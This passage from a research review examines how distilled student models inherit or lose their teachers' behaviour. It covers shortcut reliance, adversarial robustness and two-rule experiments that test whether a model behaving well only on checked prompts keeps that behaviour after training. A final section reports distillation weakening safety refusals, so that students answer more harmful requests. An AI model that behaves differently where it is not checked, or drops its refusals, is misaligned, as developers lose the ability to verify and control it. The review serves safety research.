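$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big((0.9,0.1)\,\|\,(0.95,0.05)\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big((1,0)\,\|\,(0.95,0.05)\big)\approx 0.036$$

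The student can reduce this loss only by using shape, whereas with ordinary labels it could reach zero loss from colour alone. If a more confident teacher gave the doubtful 3s only a 0.1 percent chance of being an 8, the remaining loss would be about 0.00035, a hundred times smaller. An accurate, confident teacher may therefore do little to discourage a shortcut unless the developer raises the temperature.

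The optimizer's learning rate also mattered. When Bassi and colleagues cut it from 0.01 to 0.001, keeping the same teacher, architecture and images, the output-copying student's drop between familiar and swapped colours grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points. This is close to the controlled comparison described in the introduction, although the student trained at the lower rate may just have needed more training to stop relying on colour.

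The students that copied explanations were trained to match a map of how much each pixel contributed to the teacher's answer. If the teacher ignored the colour or background, a student that used either would produce a different map and have a higher loss. Matching the maps almost closed the gap to the teacher on two tasks. On the dog task, where the teacher was the large vision-language model CLIP, the student remained 19 points behind.

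### Distilling debiased models

Chormai and colleagues' teachers, like CLIP, ignored the planted cue without special training. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) instead used teachers trained with eight debiasing methods, along with ordinary training for comparison. Several of the methods first train a biased model that relies on the shortcut. They then combine its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains little from learning the same shortcut.

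The study covered two language tasks and two image tasks:

- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where shared words are a shortcut;
- deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with the same shortcut;
- recognizing blond hair in photographs, where the person's sex is a shortcut;
- telling waterbirds from land birds, where the background is a shortcut.

For the language tasks, the shifted test sets contain hard sentence pairs such as "The judge saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the judge", which share all their words but differ in meaning. For the image tasks, the shifted score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. Cheng and colleagues used two families of language models and two of image models, each in five sizes. One of the language families, BERT, ranged from 2 to 24 layers.

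On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar data and 7.3 points below on shifted data. Most of the loss on shifted data therefore also appeared on familiar data, and the remaining 2.2 points or so could reflect greater reliance on shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues report that the gap between familiar and shifted scores changed by 12.7 points, which is inconsistent with their other two averages.

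Students of the largest teachers agreed with them more on familiar data than on shifted data, and agreement rose with the student's size. The smallest students instead agreed with their teachers more on shifted data, and their agreement fell as the teachers got larger. A larger teacher could also make a small student more biased. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up widened the smallest student's gap between familiar and shifted scores from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

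Some students correctly answered shifted examples that their teachers got wrong. Larger students sometimes became more prone to one bias and less prone to another.

To find out whether distillation caused the losses, Cheng and colleagues trained models of the student's size with the same debiasing methods but no teacher. On shifted data, these differed from the distilled students by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 7.3 points between teacher and student. This suggests size accounts for most of the gap between teacher and student. Distillation did more harm on the image tasks, where the smallest students of the second-largest teachers scored 7.5 points lower on the worst group than models trained directly. With the largest teachers, the difference was 1.9 points.

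Giving both teacher and student training data with fewer shortcuts reduced the 7.3-point loss to 5.4 points. Distilling through a series of models of intermediate size reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

### Small models and a planted shortcut

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a student's size matters more than distillation. The classifiers had to identify which of 102 web services had produced a stream of encrypted traffic. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the student had 101,000.

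Abbasi added an artificial input with eight possible values to the training data. Each value corresponded to 12 or 13 services, so it narrowed down the correct service without identifying it. The input matched the correct service with a set probability and was otherwise random. Abbasi measured a model's reliance on the input by how much its macro-F1 fell when the input changed from the right value to a wrong one. Macro-F1 is a score averaged over services that runs from 0 to 1.

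| Reliability of the shortcut in training | Distilled student | Student without a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| 90 percent | 0.196 | 0.185 | 0.103 |
| 100 percent | 0.870 | 0.945 | 0.800 |

Contrary to Abbasi's prediction, distilled students didn't rely on the shortcut more than students trained directly. When the shortcut was 50 or 90 percent reliable, both kinds of student relied on it almost twice as much as the teacher did. When it was always reliable, the distilled student relied on it somewhat less than the directly trained one. So distillation didn't cause the students' greater reliance on the shortcut, but it didn't give them the teacher's greater resistance to it either.

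Capacity is the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The teacher and student also differed in design, and the student made twice as many passes through the data. Abbasi tested shortcuts with only one student size. The teacher also partly relied on the shortcut, so it was not fully aligned.

In another test, Abbasi hid the artificial input from the student but not from its teacher. Students of teachers trained with a highly reliable shortcut were more overconfident than students of a teacher trained without one. Their calibration error was 0.0086 higher, but their accuracy was the same. A teacher's reliance on a shortcut can therefore affect a student that never sees the shortcut, although the effect here was small.

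### Rewriting and reweighting the distillation set

If a small student tends to rely on a shortcut, a developer can try to make the shortcut less useful in the distillation set. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) did this for small language models in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*. They had another language model rewrite each training example up to five times, changing features such as wording, sentence structure or shared words while keeping the correct answer the same.

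Their method, Invariance-Weighted Distillation, also gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same across versions. If $D_i$ is the average disagreement between the teacher's answers to the versions of example $i$, the example's weight is

$$w_i=e^{-D_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly disagreement counts. With $\tau=1$, an example with no disagreement has weight 1, and one with $D_i=0.2$ has weight 0.82.

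The table shows the effects of rewriting and weighting separately. HANS is the shifted test of whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing scores 50 percent. In SQuAD, the familiar test, and Natural Questions, a shifted one, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Scores on these two tests measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Student | Test | Ordinary distillation | With rewriting | With rewriting and weighting |
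|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HANS | 52.34 | 60.95 | 61.45 |
| DeBERTa | Natural Questions | 28.23 | 51.93 | 52.06 |
| DeBERTa | SQuAD (familiar) | 70.64 | 51.50 | 51.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | HANS | 51.69 | 52.79 | 54.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | Natural Questions | 40.89 | 57.12 | 57.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | SQuAD (familiar) | 75.48 | 47.96 | 48.84 |

Rewriting produced nearly all the gain on Natural Questions and most of the DeBERTa student's gain on HANS, but it lowered scores on the familiar question-answering test by 19 to 28 points. Weighting added an average of 1.6 points over rewriting alone across 16 shifted tests. Weighting made a larger difference for the Qwen student on HANS, though that student still scored only about 5 points above chance.

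Weighting could hardly have had a much larger effect, because the weights were nearly equal. In a check on 5,000 sentence pairs, the variation in weights reduced the effective number of examples by only 1.4 percent.

Kannangara and Dutta prove that the weighting reduces the share of the student's training signal that comes from irrelevant features. Their proof assumes that these features push the teacher's answers in random directions that average to zero, but a systematic shortcut pushes them in the same direction every time. If every rewritten version keeps the shortcut, a teacher that relies on it will give consistent answers and receive full weight. The method therefore depends on knowing which features to change, much as repairing the CoinRun agent depended on knowing to move the coin.

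The main results compare students only with one another, so they show which training method works best on shifted data but not how far each student diverged from its teacher.

### Non-robust features

Some useful features are invisible to people. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these changes work by altering patterns that really do predict the class. With the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

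$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose certain pixels are 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs. This pattern is a useful feature because it identifies the animal perfectly, but it is not robust because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse it.

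To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to a different class. They then trained a new network on the altered images, using those wrong classes as labels. The new network still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see. It was in effect the classifier's student, because its labels were the classifier's answers.

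They also built a dataset that was meant to keep only the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, that such datasets still contain non-robust features. In their replication, a network trained this way resisted only 2.0 percent of attacks at a common strength, while a network trained directly on attacked images (adversarial training) resisted 61.6 percent.

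Crawford and colleagues also showed that non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Some changes fool one network but not others trained the same way from different starting weights, so they depend on quirks of that network rather than patterns in the data. Such changes made up a sizable share of successful weak attacks, while stronger attacks mostly altered non-robust features.

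### Why a robust teacher can fail

Adversarial distillation is meant to make a student robust by training it to match a robust teacher's probabilities while an attacker alters the student's inputs. But a more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces this to training images that the teacher can classify robustly but the student cannot.

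The mathematical model has two robust features, $u$ and $v$. Each image consists of several patches, one containing a signal and the rest containing random noise. In most images the signal is $\alpha y u$, where $y$ is the label and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. In a few it is $\alpha y v$. The student is a small network that can learn $u$ but, by construction, cannot respond to $v$.

Both teachers in the model are robust and classify the $u$ images confidently. The teacher that Lee and Chung call bad is the more capable of the two, because it also recognizes $v$ and gives the correct label for the $v$ images with near certainty. The good teacher cannot detect $v$, so it gives each label a probability of one half on those images.

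Let $m$ be the student's score for the correct label on an attacked image, $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ the probability it assigns to that label, and $q$ the teacher's probability for the same label. The loss and its slope are

$$L=q\log(1+e^{-m})+(1-q)\log(1+e^{m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=\sigma(m)-q$$

Both teachers have $q$ close to 1 on the $u$ images. As the student learns $u$, its own probability approaches 1 and the slope shrinks towards zero.

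On a $v$ image, the student starts with $m$ near 0 and a probability of about one half. With the good teacher, $q$ is also one half, so the slope is near zero and the student learns almost nothing from the image. With the bad teacher, the slope is about $-0.5$, which keeps pushing the student to become more confident. Because the student can't use $v$, it can raise its score only by memorizing the noise in that image.

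An attacker can then add the memorized noise pattern to a new image and outweigh the signal from $u$. Lee and Chung prove that under attack, the good teacher's student makes almost no errors, while the bad teacher's student is wrong about half the time or more, even on new images that contain $u$. A handful of $v$ images in the training set is enough to cause this failure.

This is a capability failure caused by the student's limited architecture. But ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way, because the correct labels correspond to $q=1$. The bad teacher doesn't introduce the problem, since its labels are correct and confident and so have almost the same effect as training without a teacher.

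Real networks also have images they cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung trained each of four architectures 60 times on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using six training methods, and counted the training images that every run of an architecture misclassified under attack. The count was 8,979 for the compact network MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network. The largest network could learn most of the images that the smallest could not.

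They then replaced up to 20 percent of a ResNet-18 student's learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As this share grew, the student's robustness to attack fell if the teacher was confident, but stayed stable if the teacher was uncertain about the unlearnable images. These results match the theory, although a real student may find some features hard to learn rather than impossible to represent.

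Lee and Chung also compared two teachers across five methods of adversarial distillation. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which ranges from 0 to about 2.3 with ten classes. Students of the more confident teacher (entropy 0.059) resisted a standard set of attacks on 40.7 percent of test images on average. Students of the less confident teacher (entropy 1.882) resisted them on 50.6 percent and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. The teachers were different published models, so they differed in more than their confidence on unlearnable images.

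Across a larger collection of published teachers, a teacher's robustness was negatively correlated with its student's. The teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness much better. A developer can estimate this uncertainty before distillation by adversarially training one reference model, finding the images it gets wrong, and measuring each candidate teacher's entropy on them.

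## Language models trained on answers that fit two different rules

A set of prompts can be ambiguous in the same way as a set of images with a planted cue. Suppose every prompt in a distillation set asks for an answer in English, and the teacher always complies. Its answers fit both the rule "use the language the prompt asks for" and the rule "always use English". Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026), in the series *Considerations in diffuse control*, trained large language models on answers like these, then tested them on prompts where the two rules lead to different answers.

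The students already followed the requested rule before training, so training could only preserve or replace it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that behaves well wherever its developers can check, and badly elsewhere, would lose the bad behaviour after more training on the checked prompts. A developer who distils an aligned teacher has the opposite worry, that training might remove the intended behaviour.

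### Prompts, training methods and the criterion for a switch

The usual student was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In the simplest setting, each training prompt combined an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake, with a tag with an instruction to answer in English. In the test prompts, the instruction was to answer in Spanish. The student already followed the instruction on at least 95 percent of the training prompts before training, and training did not raise this share.

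| Training prompts | Test prompts | Alternative rule | Did the student switch to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag says English | Tag says Spanish | Always answer in English | Yes |
| Tag says Spanish | Tag says English | Always answer in Spanish | No |
| Tag says English, French or German | Tag says Spanish | Answer in one of those three languages | No |
| Tag says English, British English or Scottish English | Tag says Spanish | Answer in some kind of English | Yes |
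| Write like a child if the year is 2025, otherwise formally; the year is 2025 | The same, but the year is 2026 | Always write like a child | Yes |

Xu, Westover and colleagues compared four training methods, two of which were forms of reinforcement learning:

- In off-policy fine-tuning, another model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers and the student learned to reproduce them. This is distillation from sampled answers, as the introduction described it.
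- In self-distillation, the student trained on answers that it had written itself before training began.
- In reinforcement learning, the student wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The two versions used different reward functions.

They count a switch only if the student mostly stops following the original rule on the test prompts but stays competent. In an earlier note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* (2026), the same team required that no more than half of the test answers follow the original rule. ("LR" stands for learning rate, the size of each change to the weights.) The student also had to keep more than 90 percent of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

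That test was too lenient. The researchers' version of MMLU requires only a single number, so a student could pass it even after losing the ability to write a long solution. They later added the same 90 percent requirement for olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and for FollowBench, a test of following instructions.

### The student learned a rule its teacher did not follow

Off-policy fine-tuning caused the most switches. Self-distillation did better under the stricter criterion because it had damaged fewer other abilities, but the other broad conclusions stayed the same. The researchers did not choose the settings at random, so the results do not show how often such switches would occur in ordinary distillation.

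GPT-4o mini, the teacher, would have answered in Spanish when the tag said Spanish. The student therefore diverged from its teacher outside the training distribution, and did something neither model had done before. Hidden transfer of traits, which a later section covers, cannot explain this, because the teacher had no habit of ignoring the tag.

This is the result in these experiments that most resembles goal misgeneralization. When a prompt asked for Spanish, the student answered the question competently in fluent English. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, it followed a rule that had fit its training perfectly. But "always answer in English" is a very simple goal, and "habit" may be a better word for it.

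A switch can happen even when the student and teacher have the same architecture. Self-distillation, in which the two started with identical weights, sometimes caused one.

### Why would the rule change at all?

Strangely, training a student on answers it already gives can change its behaviour elsewhere. Xu, Westover and colleagues suggest regularization as one explanation and illustrate it with linear regression. The following example is modelled on theirs.

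Let the student's preference for English be $s=w_0+w_1f$, where $f$ is 0 if the tag says English and 1 if it says Spanish. The student answers in English when $s$ is positive and in Spanish when it is negative. With $w_0=1$ and $w_1=-2$, it follows the tag. During training $f$ is always 0, so the answers contain no information about $w_1$. If training also includes a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, then $w_1$ shrinks while the data hold $w_0$ close to 1:

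$$w_1(t)=-2e^{-\lambda t},\qquad s(\text{Spanish tag})\approx 1-2e^{-\lambda t}$$

Once $\lambda t$ exceeds about 0.69, the student answers in English whatever the tag says.

Even with the same data and penalty, the result depends on how the student represents the tag. Suppose $f$ is $+1$ for English and $-1$ for Spanish, and the student starts with $w_0=0$ and $w_1=1$. The training answers now require only that the two weights add up to 1, and the penalty makes each weight one half. With a Spanish tag, $s$ is then 0, so the student has no preference.

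Regularization is an incomplete explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. It should weaken every ability that training doesn't use, yet the students lost their response to the tag much faster than they lost other abilities.

Another idea is that always answering in English "saves work", because the student no longer has to read the tag. This fits several of the results, but nobody has a mechanism for it. More precisely, the student might lower its loss by ignoring an instruction that occasionally confuses it. The possible reduction is small, since a student that uses the right language 95 percent of the time can lower its loss by at most $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, per answer. In self-distillation, no reduction in expected loss is possible, because the starting weights already minimize it. The shape of the loss curves also did not strongly predict switches. Xu, Westover and colleagues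 doubt that any short general theory exists.

### Fixed flags and varied ones

Settings with a flag, where the prompt describes two behaviours and a number or date selects one, switched especially often. To check this, the researchers took settings in which a number above or below 0.9 selected the behaviour and rewrote them as direct instructions. For example, one training prompt asks for informal writing, and the matching test prompt asks for formal writing. The direct versions switched much less often. The researchers had created the number settings for an earlier project, before anyone suspected that flags mattered, so they had not picked them to produce this result.

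A flag's training and test prompts may differ by a single digit, so what the student learns from the training prompts could easily carry over to the test prompts. Researchers who test only flags may therefore overestimate how readily models switch rules.

Varying the tag prevented the switch in the language setting. When the training tags named English, French or German at random, a student that always answered in English would have got about two thirds of the training prompts wrong, so the student had to keep following the tag. It also followed the Spanish tag, even though Spanish never appeared in training and it could have learned to follow the tag only for the three training languages.

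The variety has to rule out the alternative rule. Tags for English, British English and Scottish English also gave three different instructions, but a student could follow them all reasonably well by always writing some kind of English, and the switch occurred. Developers who count distinct prompts would rate the two distillation sets as equally diverse. As with the CoinRun agent, choosing the useful kind of variety requires some idea of what the student might learn instead. In related work, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models pick up accidental correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and recommends varying sentence structure within each area.

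Mixing in ordinary instruction data did little to prevent the switch. Xu, Westover and colleagues replaced 90 percent of the training examples with unrelated instructions and answers from two public datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca. In most settings, the student then needed more steps to switch, but fewer than ten times as many. Suppose it takes 100 steps without mixing and 500 with it, at 32 examples per step. The student needs 3,200 ambiguous examples in the first case and only 1,600 in the second, so each ambiguous example has more effect.

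Mixing in unrelated answers written by the original student worked somewhat better than mixing in Alpaca. It preserved more of the student's abilities and reduced switching more. Warning the student during training that other prompts might ask for a different style had hardly any effect.

### The difference between English and Spanish

A student trained with English tags switched to always answering in English. When the researchers swapped the two languages, the student kept following the tag. The two distillation sets are equally ambiguous, so the logic of the rules alone cannot explain the difference.

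Qwen's pretraining included much more English than Spanish, and Xu, Westover and colleagues suggest that this is the cause. On this account, "always answer in English" is close to the model's default, so training only has to weaken the effect of the instruction that overrides it, while "always answer in Spanish" would require a new default. If that is right, an inductive bias from pretraining determined what the student learned from an aligned teacher.

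The researchers, who proposed this explanation after seeing the result, call it unsatisfying, but it has some independent support. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* that models often answer in a language the user did not ask for, and that base models and English-centric instruction-tuned models are more prone to this. Those models were not students in a distillation experiment, so the finding shows only that the default exists.

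The student can also learn to always answer in Spanish. In the earlier note on learning rates, the team wrote instructions in Spanish that said to answer in Spanish if a flag is 0 and otherwise in English. The questions were still in English. After training only with the flag at 0, the student switched to answering in Spanish regardless of the flag. In another setting, where the training prompts asked for Spanish in capital letters, the student switched only if the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question) was also in Spanish.

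A fixed preference for English cannot explain these cases. The student's default may depend on the language of the instructions, and training may tend to strengthen whichever default the prompt already favours. But the Spanish setting also had an explicit flag, and flags generally switch more readily, so the cause is uncertain.

Swapping the languages is also a weaker test than it looks, because it changes the distillation set and not the student. No one seems to have taken two students that differ only in how much Spanish was in their pretraining data and trained them on the same answers. Small changes in wording can have equally large effects with no obvious link to pretraining. For example, a student trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, but one trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals.

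### What changed when the distillation set stayed the same

The learning-rate experiments come closer to a controlled test, because the student, the teacher and the answers were the same in each comparison. The student trained by LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows, usually eight in these experiments. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

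If a high learning rate causes a switch in 100 steps, one would expect a rate ten times lower to need about 1,000. The earlier note reports cases where the equivalent of 6,000 steps at the lower rate was not enough, and some where even 50,000 was not. The optimizer's settings therefore affected which rule the student followed, not just how soon it switched, at least within any practical amount of training. High learning rates also damaged other abilities in many settings, which may explain part of the effect.

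Larger Qwen students switched more readily than smaller ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since earlier work suggested that planted behaviours persist more strongly in larger models. With visual shortcuts, by contrast, small students were generally more vulnerable. Size may not be the cause, because Alibaba trained most of its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation and its largest ones differently, and the best learning rate for this kind of training may depend on size.

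The choice of teacher also mattered, even though all the teachers followed the same rule on the training prompts. Chance had a considerable effect too, since ten runs that differed only in the order of the examples took different numbers of steps to switch. The team uses a margin of error of a factor of four. A single run in which the student kept the original rule is therefore weak evidence that it would do so again.

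### Does training on fixed answers simply damage instruction following?

A critic of the experiments suggested instead that training on any fixed set of answers may make a model worse at following instructions, and that ignoring the language tag is one result of this.

The objection rests on an experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The AI company sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell at every practical learning rate.

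One might expect no change at all, because the model's own answers exert no pull on it on average. If $p(a)$ is the probability it gives to answer $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\nabla\log p(a)\big]=0$$

But a real batch contains only a few answers, so its average differs a little from zero. For a yes-or-no choice that the model makes with probability 0.9, a batch of 32 gives a random pull with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/32}$, about 0.05. After a few such steps the model has changed, but the answers still come from the old version, so training gradually becomes more off-policy. The answers tend to pull the model back towards its old behaviour on the training prompts, but nothing pulls it back on other prompts.

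Thinking Machines' account fits some of the two-rule results well. Reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling new answers from the student, caused fewer switches than training on another model's fixed answers. The account also weakens the evidence from mixing in ordinary instruction data, because those answers didn't come from the student and training on them may itself have done damage.

Xu, Westover and colleagues replied that many switches occurred at a low learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$, where they would not expect this explanation to hold and where instruction-following scores were mostly intact. They accept that some runs at high learning rates did more damage than they would like. In response, they also tightened the criterion, so a student must now keep more than 90 percent of its FollowBench score.

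That requirement makes a general decline in instruction following an unlikely explanation for the switches that meet it. If the student followed all instructions a tenth less often, it would still obey the tag about nine times in ten, but a switch means that it obeys at most half the time. A general decline is even harder to reconcile with the pattern of results. It should also have affected the student trained on English, French and German tags, yet that student still answered in Spanish when asked. There is also no obvious reason it would spare a student trained on Spanish alone.

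The critic could still be right about what starts the change. Random drift may make the student less reliable at following instructions that training doesn't cover, and the student's biases may then determine which of those instructions it stops following. Benchmarks would miss a loss limited to a few kinds of instruction.

### Damage to long reasoning

Training on another model's answers can also harm a student's abilities. In companion experiments, researchers trained several students, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, on other models' answers to the general chat prompts in Alpaca. They tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly did not fall. Some students did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the largest drops on the hardest questions. Removing the few simple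 mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

Weaker teachers tended to do more harm, but Qwen students also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than the students, so a weak teacher is not the only cause. The difficulty of predicting the training text does not explain the damage either. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a small Llama model were harder for students to predict than its chat answers, yet training on the lists did much less harm.

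To test whether training had damaged the weights in general, the researchers labelled half the training examples "mode A" and half "mode B", and used the other model's answers only in mode B. The student later reasoned badly with "mode B" in its prompt and normally with "mode A". It had kept the ability to reason normally but had learned not to use it in mode B.

They think the cause is an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Reinforcement learning had taught each student to solve problems with its own habits of checking, formatting and breaking a problem into steps. A Qwen model normally lays out its mathematics in a structured format, for example, and it stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers. Several further results fit this explanation:

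- A little training on the student's own earlier answers to chat prompts, with no mathematics benchmarks involved, usually restored most of its performance.
- Starting a solution with some text from the original Qwen helped the damaged Qwen student more quickly than it helped a Llama model.
- Models with a separate reasoning mode kept their ability if they trained on the other model's answers with reasoning switched off and used reasoning only in the test.

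A student that learned from its own answers to talk like a pirate lost little performance except on IFEval, which penalizes the style directly. So changing only the tone is fairly harmless, perhaps because the underlying steps are still the student's own.

Recovery was sometimes incomplete. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen students recovered fully but a 70-billion-parameter Llama student did not. Giving a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed its gap with the original model but did not close it, and further reinforcement learning helped only sometimes.

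This is a capability failure, because the wrong solutions serve no other goal, but it is a shallow one. Most of these students could still do the mathematics by Shah and colleagues' provisional test, under which a model counts as capable if a little tuning brings out the ability. The damage from a given teacher varied a lot between students, so it depended both on the teacher and on how its style suited the student.

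A student can fit its teacher's answers closely and still generalize poorly. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained students on long solutions from either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek-R1 students had a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks than the gpt-oss-120b students, partly because they had learned their teacher's tendency to explore redundant lines of thought and often got stuck in them. Training on a selected part of the same data raised scores by an average of 3.6 percent across five benchmarks.

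Training on the student's own current text avoids much of this damage. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model learning to write shorter solutions kept its accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers kept resampling its training answers from the model as it changed, but its accuracy fell substantially when they used a fixed set of answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) similarly reports better results on new tasks and less forgetting when a model trains on its own answers, scored by a copy of itself that has a demonstration in its prompt.

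On-policy distillation can also restore instruction-following ability that a model has lost in later training. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its IFEval score fell from 85 to 45 percent. With 30 percent chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79 percent. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, which raised the score to 83 percent. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36 to 41 percent.

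A student can recover a lost skill without returning to its original rule. In the two-rule experiments, some students trained at high learning rates became worse at olympiad problems. Training these students on a small number of solutions written by the original student or by a weaker model, in one case ten steps of four solutions each, often restored most of the lost performance, but the students largely kept the new rule.

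## Refusal behaviour lost when a language model is distilled

A teacher model with safety training answers ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones. If a developer distils it using only ordinary requests, the teacher's answers fit both the rule "answer unless the request is harmful" and the rule "answer everything". The two-rule experiments had the same kind of ambiguity. Here the student is usually a chat model with its own safety training, so it may both fail to learn the teacher's refusals and lose its own.

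### Distillation on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the loss of refusal behaviour in three model families. They distilled LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into students of 2 to 3 billion from the same family, using about 11,400 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the dataset's reference answers.

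They also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while the plain template puts the request under ordinary headings. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered on two benchmarks. All these tests used the chat template, as a deployed model would.

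| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Distilled, plain template | Distilled, chat template | Chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
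| Qwen, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation with the chat template made every student answer harmful requests more often. It also made them better at ordinary tasks, so the loss of refusals is closer to goal misgeneralization than to a capability failure. A student that answers a dangerous request well is being helpful competently, but without the limit its developers intended. Most of the students still refused most harmful requests.

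With the plain template, the rate rose by more than about 3 points only for LLaMA on HarmBench. That result may be specific to one setting, because the same student scored 12.6 percent when Budathoki and colleagues reversed the KL divergence.

The plain template may protect refusals only because what a student learns in one format carries over weakly to another. Gemma's score on ordinary tasks, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after training with the chat template but only to 23.6 with the plain one. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation, but their argument depends on the unusual LLaMA figure. When they tested the plain-template students in the plain format, the rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench was 13 to 21 points higher than for the original students in that format. Developers who train in one format therefore need to test refusals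 in others too.

Budathoki and colleagues also varied whether the LLaMA and Gemma teachers and students used the chat template or a plain one. Harmful answers rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student had the chat template, changed by less than 1 point when only the teacher had it, and rose by 4.1 to 35.3 points when both had it. They conclude that the student's template matters most, but the larger increase when both models had the chat template suggests that the combination matters more. Fine-tuning on the reference answers in the chat template was enough to raise Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2 percent. Using the plain template for the teacher seems to have prevented most of that loss of refusal behaviour, and their account does not explain why.

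### Refusal directions

Budathoki and colleagues looked for the cause in the students' internal signals. Earlier research had found that a single direction in those signals largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To estimate it, they averaged a layer's signals over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$d=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

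The distance between the two averages measures how strongly the model separates the two kinds of prompt. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training measures how far the direction has turned. A value of 1 means it has not turned, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees.

After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for LLaMA. With the plain template, it was at least 0.97. The separation fell from 369 to 176 in the Gemma student that used the chat template, and from 118 to 83 in the Qwen student. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusal depends partly on the markers in the chat template, and that training on thousands of harmless exchanges with those markers weakens their connection to refusal.

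The LLaMA results fit this account less well. With the chat template, LLaMA's harmful answers on HarmBench more than tripled, but the separation fell by only 9 percent. The harmless prompts also came from the dataset the students had trained on, so some of the turning may reflect changes in how the students represent familiar prompts. In a small test of causation, Budathoki and colleagues added the original direction back into the plain-template students. On 40 harmful prompts, this cut harmful answers from 7.5–15 percent to 0–5 percent. They did not report whether these students also began to refuse harmless requests.

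### Were the teachers aligned?

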